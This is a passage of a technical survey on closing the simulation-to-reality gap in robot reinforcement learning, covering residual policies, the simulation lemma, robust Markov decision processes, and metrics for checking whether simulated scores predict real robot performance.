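Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, used a policy trained on about 1,000 human demonstrations as the baseline for a wheeled humanoid with two five-fingered hands. This policy plans a whole sequence of movements at once, 870 numbers in all, far too many to adjust by trial and error, so the residual corrects only the 29 joint commands of the current step. On picking up a woolly ball, success rose from 14 to 64 per cent after 134 attempts,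 about 15 minutes of robot time. On passing a package from one hand to the other, it rose from 23 to 64 per cent after 343 attempts, or 76 minutes. Both policies started from the same arrangement of objects, and the evaluators didn't know which policy they were judging. With the correction, the robot still failed in more than a third of trials, and a person had to reset the scene and label the results during training.

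Other teams speed up learning by having a person intervene during training, as in *Res-HIL* (2026) and *HiL-ResRL* (2026). In *Res-HIL*, the residual learns from these interventions which corrections to make where the frozen policy fails.

### Retraining the whole policy instead

A team can also continue training the entire policy on the plant. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes this for a one-tenth-scale car, after 10 million training steps in simulation. The real car at first drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and crashed. Its reward returned to the simulated level after a little more than 50,000 steps, or about 42 minutes at 20 commands per second. Some residuals took at least as long, but the tasks differ too much to compare directly. The trials within *SPARR* are better evidence that a good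 baseline reduces the data needed.

Retraining can also destroy what the policy learned in simulation. *Simulation Distillation* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning on real robots often caused performance to collapse. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) attributes such failures to a critic that hasn't yet adapted to the real data, much like the early drop in residual training. Its recipe is to keep using stored earlier experience, update the policy less often than the critic, and take small training steps. This worked reliably in more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a race car. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but its robot test was in simulation, and the remaining forgetting can still be too much. Residual training leaves the baseline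 unchanged, so removing the residual restores the old controller exactly.

During training, a policy without a limit can issue any command the actuators accept, including full reversals at every step, which wear out gears and valves. A residual's random commands can't exceed its limit. Ankile and colleagues found that policies trained without the frozen baseline became faster but too aggressive for a real robot. A crash is unacceptable on a tokamak, unlike on a model car, so a small limit is a strong reason to use a residual on expensive plants.

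### When the baseline is structurally wrong

A residual can't stabilize every baseline. In the earlier example with a 5-millisecond delay, a baseline with a gain of 400 is unstable, and only gains up to roughly 250 work. To stabilize that baseline, the residual would have to cancel at least three-eighths of its command. A residual limited to 10 per cent of the command can't do that, however long it trains. It is better to lower the baseline's gain than to raise the limit, because a high enough limit would give up most of the protection.

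Restricting the residual's direction can have the same effect. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) suppresses corrections that oppose the original policy. In one of the *SPARR* tasks, the original policy had trained on round pegs and couldn't turn a rectangular peg to fit its hole. The residual succeeded in all 20 trials by turning the peg against the original policy's command. A rule that suppresses opposing corrections would probably have blocked this.

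Learning also stalls if the baseline almost never succeeds. When the only reward is for success, a policy with a 14 per cent success rate succeeds about 19 times in 134 attempts even before it improves. A policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would probably not succeed at all in that many. Guo, Akinola and colleagues report that their residual can't recover performance when the original policy has near-zero success on the real robot. Ankile and colleagues report that theirs can't discover a fundamentally different strategy. *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids this restriction by choosing between the old policy's command and a new policy's instead of adding them. It overcame a much worse starting policy, but performed worse early on.

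The history of the residual's corrections helps show when the baseline needs redesigning. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* treats persistent corrections as a sign of a systematic mismatch between the original policy and the plant rather than a passing disturbance. If the residual in the chilled room stays at its limit for days, an engineer should check the coil and retune the PID loop before raising that limit.

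## Bounding the loss when the model is wrong

Limiting the size of a residual limits the harm it can do, because the baseline controller keeps the loop stable. A policy that controls the plant alone has no such backup, but its performance gap is still bounded if the simulator's error is small at every step. For long tasks, this bound is usually too weak to be useful. Robust methods therefore look for the policy with the best worst-case performance over a set of possible plants, rather than relying on one simulator.

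### The simulation lemma

The best-known bound on the performance gap is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm builds a model of an unknown system by exploring it, and they used the lemma to determine how accurate the model had to be before the algorithm could plan with it. Their version limits the error in each transition probability separately. A simpler and now common version limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

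Suppose the simulator and the plant have the same states, actions and rewards, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that for every state and action, the simulated and real distributions of the next state are at most $d$ apart in total variation. For one fixed policy, let $V_{\text{sim}}(s)$ and $V_{\text{real}}(s)$ be the expected returns from state $s$. Each equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state $s'$. Subtracting one from the other cancels the immediate rewards and leaves

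$$V_{\text{real}}(s) - V_{\text{sim}}(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[V_{\text{real}}(s') - V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big] + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\big[V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big]\Big).$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the two values in any state. The first term on the right is then at most $\gamma\Delta$. The bracket after it compares two averages of the same function, whose values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a share $d$ of the probability from one end of that range to the other changes the average by $d/(1-\gamma)$, and nothing can change it more. So $\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \gamma d/(1-\gamma)$, and therefore

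$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 0.01$, the bound is 99. The highest possible return is 100, so a policy that earns 100 in simulation is guaranteed a return of only 1 on the plant. With $d = 0.001$ the bound is 9.9, which is more useful, but a $d$ that small is very hard to verify. Estimating the probability of an event with even odds to a standard error of 0.001 takes 250,000 trials from the same state.

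Training in the simulator roughly doubles the possible loss, because the simulator may overestimate the value of the policy that performs best there and underestimate the value of the policy that would have been best on the plant. Each error can be as large as the bound for a single policy, so the trained policy can fall short of the best by up to twice that bound (Lobel and Parr, 2024, *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*).

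### Why long horizons weaken the bound

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice. It is roughly the number of steps that count towards the return, here 100, and the simulator can be wrong at each of them. It is also the most return that a single wrong transition can lose, since the plant could land in a state where it never earns another reward. An error in the simulated reward is much less serious because it affects only the step where it occurs. Its effect grows linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. If every simulated reward is wrong by 0.01, the return changes by at most 1 point.

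The lemma does overcount. It treats the simulator as if it could misplace another 1 per cent of the probability at every step without end, although the total probability is only 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the simulated and real state distributions still overlap. At least a share $1-d$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-d)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. Adding up the rest gives

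$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d)}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is 49.7 instead of 99 when $d = 0.01$, and 9.0 instead of 9.9 when $d = 0.001$. Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it, so a tighter bound requires further assumptions about the plant or the policy. In their example, one system stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. The other is identical except that at each step it has probability $d$ of entering a state with no reward and no exit. A simulator that never loses the plasma and a tokamak that loses it once in 100 steps on average would be such a pair.

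The most useful one is that the plant can recover. Lecture slides by Jamieson of the University of Washington state the lemma as an exact identity, in which the simulator's errors matter only if they change the average value of the next state. If the values of the best and worst states differ by at most $C$, one wrong transition reduces the value by at most $C$, and the bound becomes $\gamma d C/(1-\gamma)$. In a room that recovers from any disturbance within minutes, $C$ might be 10. The bound for $d = 0.01$ is then 9.9 instead of 99.

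Smoothness helps with machines that behave almost deterministically. If the simulator predicts 22.00 °C and the room always reaches 22.01 °C, the two distributions have no outcome in common. Their total variation distance is 1, so the lemma gives no useful bound, even though the simulator is excellent. If we assume that the value changes by at most 2 points per degree, a 0.01-degree error loses at most 0.02 points per step, and the total loss is at most $0.99 \times 0.02/0.01$, or about 2 points. The assumption fails near a threshold, such as the angle at which a block tips over, where a tiny error can lose all of the value.

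The lemma also uses the simulator's largest error over all states, including those the policy never visits. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces it with the average error over the states that the policy visits in the simulator, but doubles the constant. If the simulator is wrong by 0.1 in one of 100 visited situations and exact in the others, the average error is only 0.001. For simulators learned from logs, the survey gives another version with an added term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result as a sign that further progress has to come from how the simulator is trained, because the general analysis can't be improved much further.

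### Choosing for the worst plant in a set

Robust planning uses uncertainty about the model to choose the policy, not just to calculate the possible loss afterwards. Suppose a controller must choose once between two actions. Action A earns a reward of 10 if it succeeds, and action B earns 7. If either fails, it earns no reward and causes a loss of 200. The best estimate of the failure probability is 1 per cent for both, but engineers know B much better than A.

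| Action | Worst plausible failure probability | Expected payoff at 1 per cent | Expected payoff in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 per cent | 7.9 | −0.5 |
| B | 1.2 per cent | 4.93 | 4.52 |

A planner that optimises for the estimates picks A, and one that optimises for the worst case picks B. The second choice depends on the range of failure probabilities considered plausible for A. A's worst-case payoff is $10 - 210p$, where $p$ is the top of that range, so the worst-case planner also picks A if engineers can rule out failure probabilities above about 2.6 per cent.

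A robust Markov decision process extends this choice to many steps. It replaces the single dynamics model with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ of all the dynamics the designer considers possible. The planner then applies the worst-case criterion from the delay example, $\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P)$, where $J(\pi, P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$.

Researchers often describe this as a game in which an imaginary adversary sees the policy and then picks the worst dynamics in the set. Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) and a 2005 article by Iyengar, which first appeared as the technical report *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), made these problems practical to solve.

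Iyengar's main condition is rectangularity. Each state and action has its own set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible next-state distributions, and the adversary's choice in one place never restricts its choices elsewhere or later. The long game then splits into separate one-step problems, and the best worst-case value satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

$$V(s) = \max_a \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

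Robust value iteration solves it as follows:

1. Start with any guess for the values $V$, such as zero everywhere, and choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ with the lowest average of reward plus discounted next value.
3. Set the new value of each state to the highest of these results over the available actions.
4. If any value changed by $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(4\gamma)$ or more, return to step 2 with the new values.
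5. Otherwise stop, and let the policy take the action with the highest result in each state.

Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ about 460 passes reduce it to a hundredth of its initial size. When the procedure stops, the values are within $\varepsilon/4$ of the correct ones.

Only step 2 differs from ordinary value iteration, and it is often easy. If $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains every distribution within a total variation distance $d$ of an estimate, the adversary moves probability $d$ from the best outcomes to the worst. For action A, moving 4 per cent of the probability from a payoff of 10 to a loss of 200 lowers the expected payoff by $0.04 \times 210 = 8.4$, from 7.9 to −0.5. For sets based on relative entropy, another measure of the difference between distributions, Nilim and El Ghaoui reported in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems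 with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003) that robustness adds practically no computation.

### What rectangularity leaves out

Physical uncertainty is rarely rectangular, because one friction coefficient affects every state of a robot. Suppose a robot crosses two patches of floor. High friction gives it a 10 per cent chance of tripping on the first patch, and low friction gives it a 10 per cent chance of slipping on the second. Friction is either high on both patches or low on both, so the robot falls in at most 10 per cent of crossings. A rectangular adversary can choose high friction on the first patch and low friction on the second, which raises the chance of a fall to 19 per cent. The resulting guarantee is still valid, but it allows for a combination of frictions that cannot occur.

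Rectangularity can also remove the benefit of memory. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), describes a plant with two settings. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0, and the plant then returns to the start. Nobody knows which setting is which. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best policy without memory chooses at random and has a return of 24.9. A policy with memory can use the result of its first try to choose correctly from then on, for a return of 49.3. But with Iyengar's kind of set, the adversary picks the outcome of each setting separately, so both can lead to the bad state. Every policy then has a worst case of 0, so robust value iteration can't be used to separate good policies from bad ones.

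Iyengar warns that his adversary, which can choose again at every visit to a state, doesn't suit a plant whose dynamics are fixed but unknown. Grand-Clément also treats a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, under which the adversary chooses separately for each state but jointly for all the actions there. The problem remains tractable, although the best policy may need to choose some actions at random.

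Without any such condition, the problem becomes intractable. Grand-Clément credits Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with showing that the best policy may then depend on the whole history, and adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Take a network of one-way roads between towns, where the only reward is 1 for each visit to the starting town. The policy makes no decisions. The adversary picks the probability of taking each road. The probabilities leading out of each town must add up to 1, and so must those leading in, which links the adversary's choices across all the towns. To minimize the reward, the adversary has to delay every return to the start as long as possible. It achieves the lowest possible reward only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is a classic NP-hard problem, meaning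 that no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time.

### Sizing the set from data

If the set comes from data, its size can follow from a chosen confidence level. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), the preprint by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, builds a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, then finds the policy with the best worst case over that region. Iyengar gives a recipe for each state and action. Let $\hat p$ be the observed frequencies of the next states after $n$ trials. The set contains every distribution $p$ with

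$$\sum_{s'} p(s') \log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')} \;\le\; \frac{q}{2n},$$

where the left side is the relative entropy and $q$ comes from the table of the chi-squared distribution. For two possible outcomes and 95 per cent confidence, $q$ is 3.84.

Suppose action A has failed once in 100 trials. The set then includes failure probabilities up to about 3.5 per cent, which makes A's worst case 2.6, so B's 4.52 is still better. After 10 failures in 1,000 trials, the estimate is still 1 per cent, but the upper end of the set falls to about 1.7 per cent. A's worst case rises to 6.5, so the robust choice changes from B to A. The formula is a large-sample approximation and is crude when there is only one failure.

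More possible outcomes require more data. With 100 possible next states, $q$ is about 123, so the same radius takes 32 times as many trials. A guarantee for the whole policy also requires every set to contain its true distribution at the same time. If each of 1,000 sets has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, about 50 will miss, so each set needs a much higher confidence level. Grand-Clément notes that the policy achieves its worst-case return on the plant with at least the probability that the whole set contains the true dynamics.

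### Adversarial training

Robust value iteration visits every state in turn, which is impossible for a robot with dozens of continuous measurements. Adversarial training approximates the game with two neural networks, the policy and an adversary. The adversary pushes the simulated robot or alters its physics within fixed limits, and earns a reward whenever the policy does badly. Training alternates between improving the policy against the current adversary and improving the adversary against the new policy. Domain randomization instead draws the disturbances at random and maximises the average score.

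This method gives no guarantee, because the adversary searches for bad conditions by trial and error and can miss the worst ones. The true worst-case score may therefore be lower than the lowest score it finds. The adversary can also use only the disturbances that the designer provides. An adversary that can push a robot but can't delay the robot's commands won't reveal that the gain of 400 fails at a delay of 5 milliseconds.

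Alternating between training the policy and training the adversary may not converge either. On the plant with two settings, if the policy always picks the first, the adversary learns to make that setting bad. The policy then switches to the second, the adversary follows, and the policy may never learn the better solution of trying a setting and remembering the result. If the adversary is too strong early on, the policy fails every time and has no successes to learn from.

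### Kinship with H-infinity control

Control engineers have used a similar game since the 1980s. In H-infinity control, the designer uses one model of the plant and lets an adversary add a disturbance $w$ at every step. The designer then chooses the controller that minimises the largest possible ratio of the size of the resulting deviations to the size of the disturbance. Size here means the square root of the sum of squares over time.

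For the loop $x(k+1) = 0.8\,x(k) + w(k)$, the worst disturbance is a constant one, which produces a deviation $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ times its own size. By the small-gain theorem, the loop therefore remains stable under any stable effect missing from the simulator that feeds back less than a fifth of the deviation, even if the effect includes delays and lags. The 87 per cent margin for Åström and Murray's cruise controller comes from the same kind of calculation.

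Both methods solve a game between a controller and an adversary, and both can solve it one step at a time. The H-infinity adversary is penalized for large disturbances, while the adversary in a robust Markov decision process may use the worst member of the set at every step without penalty. H-infinity control gives a stability guarantee that covers unmodelled dynamics, which a parameter range does not, but the standard calculation needs a linear model. A robust Markov decision process allows any dynamics and any reward, including a sudden large loss. However, its guarantee is about the average return, which can be acceptable even if a small share of runs fail.

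### How many samples robustness needs

Recent theoretical work studies how much data a learner needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) adds a constraint, such as a limit on total wear, that must hold even in the worst case. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, its algorithm needs on the order of $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper describes this as the first such guarantee for the constrained problem. It also shows that the best policy may have to track how much of the constrained quantity it can still use.

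For 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and a tolerance of 1, the formula gives $10^{14}$. This is an upper limit for the hardest problems, not an estimate for a typical one. Doubling the horizon $H$ multiplies the number by 32. Counting states is also impractical for most machines, because ten measurements with ten levels each give ten billion states.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid the count in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*. They assume that all possible dynamics are mixtures of certain basic ones, which may be unknown. Their method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ takes about four times the data. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers the long-run average reward, which suits plants that run without a natural end. None of these results applies to a plant outside the ambiguity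 set.

### Too much caution and too little

Critics of worst-case planning usually object that it gives up performance to guard against plants that don't exist. If action A fails only 1 per cent of the time, choosing B loses 2.97 points at every decision. Widening the uncertainty set increases the loss, as widening the ranges does in domain randomization.

One reply is to judge policies by regret, the difference between a policy's return and the best possible return on the same plant, as Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013) do in *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*. Suppose A's failure probability could reach 3 per cent instead of 5. Its worst-case payoff is then 3.7, so worst-case planning still picks B. But A can fall behind B by at most 1.23, while B can fall behind A by 3.38, so a planner that minimises the maximum regret picks A. That is sensible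 when only electricity bills are at stake. Where a failure could destroy the machine, the caution of worst-case planning may be justified, provided the failure penalty in the reward is realistic.

A more serious objection is that the set may not contain the plant at all. Muratore and colleagues stress that a simulator remains an approximation even when its parameters are very accurate. Confidence regions don't account for this because they measure only parameter uncertainty within the chosen equations. Fitting a model without a delay to the chilled room, which had a five-minute delay, gave parameter values about half the true ones. More recordings of the same test would have shrunk the set around those wrong values and made the guarantee look stronger.

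Defenders of robust methods can answer that a near miss does limited harm. If some member of the set is within a total variation distance $d'$ of the plant, the simulation lemma applies to that member, and so

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\ge\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P) - \frac{\gamma d'}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the guarantee drops by at most 9.9 points if the set misses the plant by $d' = 0.001$, and by up to 99 points if $d' = 0.01$. Engineers can reduce $d'$ by adding delays and lags to the model, or by making the set larger than the statistics require. They have to estimate $d'$ from measurements on the plant, because they can't calculate it from the simulators, however many they include.

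## Measuring the gap and predicting real performance

An engineer who can run policies on the plant can measure the gap directly instead of relying on worst-case bounds. The right measure depends on whether the simulator is meant to reproduce the plant's trajectories, predict a policy's score, or rank several policies correctly. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

### Replaying real runs

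The cheapest test of trajectories is open-loop replay. The engineer takes the commands recorded during a real run, starts the simulator in the same state, feeds it the same commands and compares the results. Aljalbout and colleagues define the offline replay error over $T$ steps as

$$E_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\| s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \big\|^2 .$$

The test needs only existing logs. The engineer should first put the measurements on a common scale, because a sum of squared metres and squared degrees depends on the choice of units.

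Open-loop replay can make a good simulator look inaccurate. In the earlier plant, a deviation grows by 20 per cent per step when nothing corrects it, so a sensor error of 0.001 in the starting state puts even a perfect simulator off by about 1.5 after 40 steps. Restarting the simulation from the recorded state every few steps avoids most of this error. A bad simulator, such as the one that omits Åström and Murray's hidden lags, can also pass an open-loop replay test.

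In closed-loop replay, the same policy controls the simulator and the physical system from matched starting states, responding to the measurements from each. This test includes sensor errors and the effect of feedback. However, two acceptable runs can look very different, for instance if a robot passes an obstacle on the left in one and on the right in the other. Comparing outcomes, such as whether and when each run failed, is then more useful.

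### Scores and rankings

For $N$ policies, let $x_i$ be the simulated score of policy $i$ and $y_i$ its real score. The mean signed gap, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - y_i)$, is positive if the simulator overestimates real scores on average. Gaps of opposite sign cancel in this mean, so the individual gaps are worth reporting too.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

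$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks instead of the scores. It treats a swap between two nearly equal policies like a swap between a good one and a bad one. To correct this, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, one finds all the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest difference in real score among them, and averages the results:

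$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \; |y_i - y_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\text{simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}\big].$$

Zero is a perfect ranking. Suppose five policies have these success rates:

| Policy | Simulated | Real | Signed gap | Largest rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
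| D | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Simulation overstates success by 0.21 on average, and policy A, which has the highest simulated score, comes third on the plant. An engineer who picked A would give up 15 percentage points compared with B. The Pearson correlation of about 0.92 and the MMRV of 0.07 both look good despite these errors, while the Spearman correlation of 0.70 reflects more of the problem. Subtracting 0.21 from every simulated score would remove the average error, but the ranking would not change and A's score would still be 14 points too high.

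Most of the Pearson correlation comes from policies D and E, which perform poorly both in simulation and in reality. Among A, B and C alone, the correlation is −0.33. Including obviously bad policies will therefore make almost any simulator look predictive, although in practice the choice is usually among the good ones.

Five policies are also too few to estimate this correlation precisely, and the standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.99. The real scores are uncertain too. With 20 real trials per policy, the 15-point difference between A and B is only about one standard error, and around 80 trials per policy would be needed for it to be two.

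Some studies pool tasks to get more data points. *H2RBench* (2026), a robot benchmark with four methods per task, pools 16 method-task pairs because rank statistics on four points are unstable. But a pooled correlation can mostly reflect which tasks are easier, which hides ranking errors within each task. Suppose policies A and B have success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy task in simulation, but 0.8 and 0.9 in reality. On a hard task, their rates are 0.2 and 0.1 in simulation, but 0.1 and 0.2 in reality. The simulated ranking is wrong on both tasks, yet the pooled correlation is 0.96. *H2RBench* reduces this risk by also reporting MMRV within each task.

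### Navigation and the sliding robots

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, asked whether the results of a simulated navigation contest, the 2019 Habitat Challenge, would hold on a real wheeled robot. The robot had to drive to a given point using a camera and its known position. The team trained nine policies in the Habitat simulator with different cameras and simulator settings. They scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room with cardboard obstacles in three different arrangements and imported the scans into the simulator.

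Each policy drove five routes in each arrangement, three times in the room and three times in its simulated copy, for a total of 405 real and 405 simulated runs. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated runs took less than a minute. Kadian and colleagues scored the policies by success rate and by SPL, which is zero for a failed run and, for a successful run, the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path travelled.

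With the contest's settings, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. By SPL, 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order in simulation and in reality.

One cause was the simulator's treatment of collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, and the SPL calculation measured each step as a straight line between the robot's start and end positions, even if that line passed through the wall. Policies learned to take shortcuts by sliding, but the real robot stopped on contact. In simulated tests across a larger set of scanned buildings, the three policies trained with sliding had an average SPL of 0.61 with sliding on and 0.34 with it off.

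The team then tried sliding on and off at eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. They picked the setting with the highest correlation, which had no sliding and no movement error.

| | Contest settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation, SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Reversed pairs, SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Mean signed gap, SPL | +0.10 | −0.05 |

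The team chose the settings using the same nine policies and real runs, so these correlations are the results of a fit. With only nine policies, the rough 95 per cent interval is −0.55 to 0.75 around the first success correlation and 0.41 to 0.97 around the second. Turning sliding off is easy to justify anyway, since the real robot doesn't slide, but removing the movement error is not, because no real robot moves exactly as commanded. Tuning for correlation can thus favour a physically false setting. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model was wrong.

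Training with sliding also hurt performance on the real robot less than might be expected. The three policies trained with it reached a real SPL of 0.58 to 0.64, well inside the range of the other six (0.33 to 0.74). Even under the contest settings, the simulator ranked the best real policy first, though only by 0.81 to 0.80. So in this room, the exploit mainly made simulated comparisons unreliable. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) followed the recommendation to turn sliding off.

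### SIMPLER and the newer policies

Li, Hsu and colleagues extended simulated evaluation to generalist manipulation policies, each a single network that carries out many tasks from camera images and a text instruction. Their simulator suite, SIMPLER, reproduces two common robot setups. The policies had trained on real data, so they could not have learned to exploit the simulator's flaws.

The team tuned the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until replayed commands reproduced the real arm's recorded motion. They also placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the colours of the objects and the arm to real images, but did not try to copy each scene exactly. On three tasks with six policies, the average correlation was 0.924 and the average MMRV was 0.056. Randomising the scene's appearance instead gave a correlation of 0.778 and an MMRV of 0.143.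 Ranking the policies by how well they predicted recorded commands, as one might in ordinary machine learning, gave only 0.308 and 0.375.

In the can-picking task, better replay came with better ranking. As the replay error fell from 0.432 to 0.267 and then 0.131, the MMRV fell from 0.100 to 0.070 and then 0.031. This is encouraging for replay tests, but it comes from only three settings of one task. Partial visual improvements were less reliable. In the drawer tasks, pasting in the real background and matching only the drawer raised the MMRV from 0.087 to 0.142, but also matching the robot lowered it to 0.050.

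SIMPLER also correctly predicted which of two policies would be more sensitive to the robot arm's appearance. In simulation, Octo-Base was very sensitive to the arm's colour, and RT-1-X was less so. After seeing this result, Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two.

The six policies included one from the start of training and another from 15 per cent of the way through, and weak policies like these raise the correlation just as D and E do. Later policies were harder to predict. *AutoEval* (2025), a system that runs and scores trials on real robots with little human help, found that Open-π0 performed very poorly in SIMPLER at putting a toy aubergine in a sink but often succeeded on the real robot.

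*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using five recent policies and nine tabletop tasks. It varied the appearance of the scene, the layout, the instructions and the objects. The table shows averages over these kinds of variation.

| Simulator | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
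| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER's drop from 0.92 to 0.40 can't be attributed to the change of policies alone, because the robot and the tasks changed too. There were also only five real trials per policy, task and kind of variation, and with five policies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes Spearman's correlation by 0.1. But the averages hide large differences between kinds of variation. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the instructions varied and no better than chance when the scene's appearance did, so a correlation measured under one kind of variation is a poor predictor of the correlation under another.

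Briefly training the policies on data from REALM before testing them there raised the average Spearman correlation between simulated and real performance from 0.70 to 0.875. Too much of this training made the results less informative, because the policies learned fixed movements. Any such training also means that the simulated score is for an adapted version of the policy.

### Scenes rebuilt from the real site

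Many newer simulators start from a scan of the robot's workspace. They often use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs fitted to photographs and can draw it realistically from new viewpoints. This matters for wrist cameras, which move, because SIMPLER's pasted background works only for a fixed camera. *PolaRiS* (2025) uses the technique to test generalist policies in scenes outside their training data and reports strong correlation with real tests. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) combines a phone scan of the workspace with simulated soft objects, which SIMPLER's tasks largely avoided.

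A scan captures the appearance and shape of a scene but not its friction, mass or delays, so the engineer still has to identify those. In *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), World Labs reports that its simulation matched the motion and outcome of a real two-armed packing task in open-loop replay, and that its simulations predict which policies will do better on hardware. These claims need independent tests because World Labs is describing its own product.

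### Learned video simulators

A learned video simulator predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands. It doesn't require a hand-built model of the objects, but it can predict events that would not happen. A typical error is to show a grasp succeeding when the real one would fail. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both of the video models tested made the tasks easier than they were in reality. *PlayWorld* (2026) ran each policy 20 times on the robot and 50 times in its video model, and found a correlation of 0.877 between the two sets of results. It also compared how the policies failed in each, which helps show whether the scores match for the right reasons.

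*ProWorld* (2026) adds simulated failures to its training data to reduce inflated success rates, and reports a correlation of 0.95 over three policies and four tasks. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a model trained to follow the robot's commands more faithfully cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. But the "real" results in that test came from a conventional simulator.

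*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation in this group, 0.983, from tests of six policies on 90 matched sessions each. Its video model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of commands, and GPT-5 judged from the resulting video whether the task had succeeded. This was an open-loop replay test, since the policy never reacted to the generated images. It does not show how well the model would predict the success of a policy that has to respond to the model's errors.

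Video models refine each prediction over several steps, and using fewer steps to save computing time can change which policy ranks higher. With two steps, some of the models in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order.

### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

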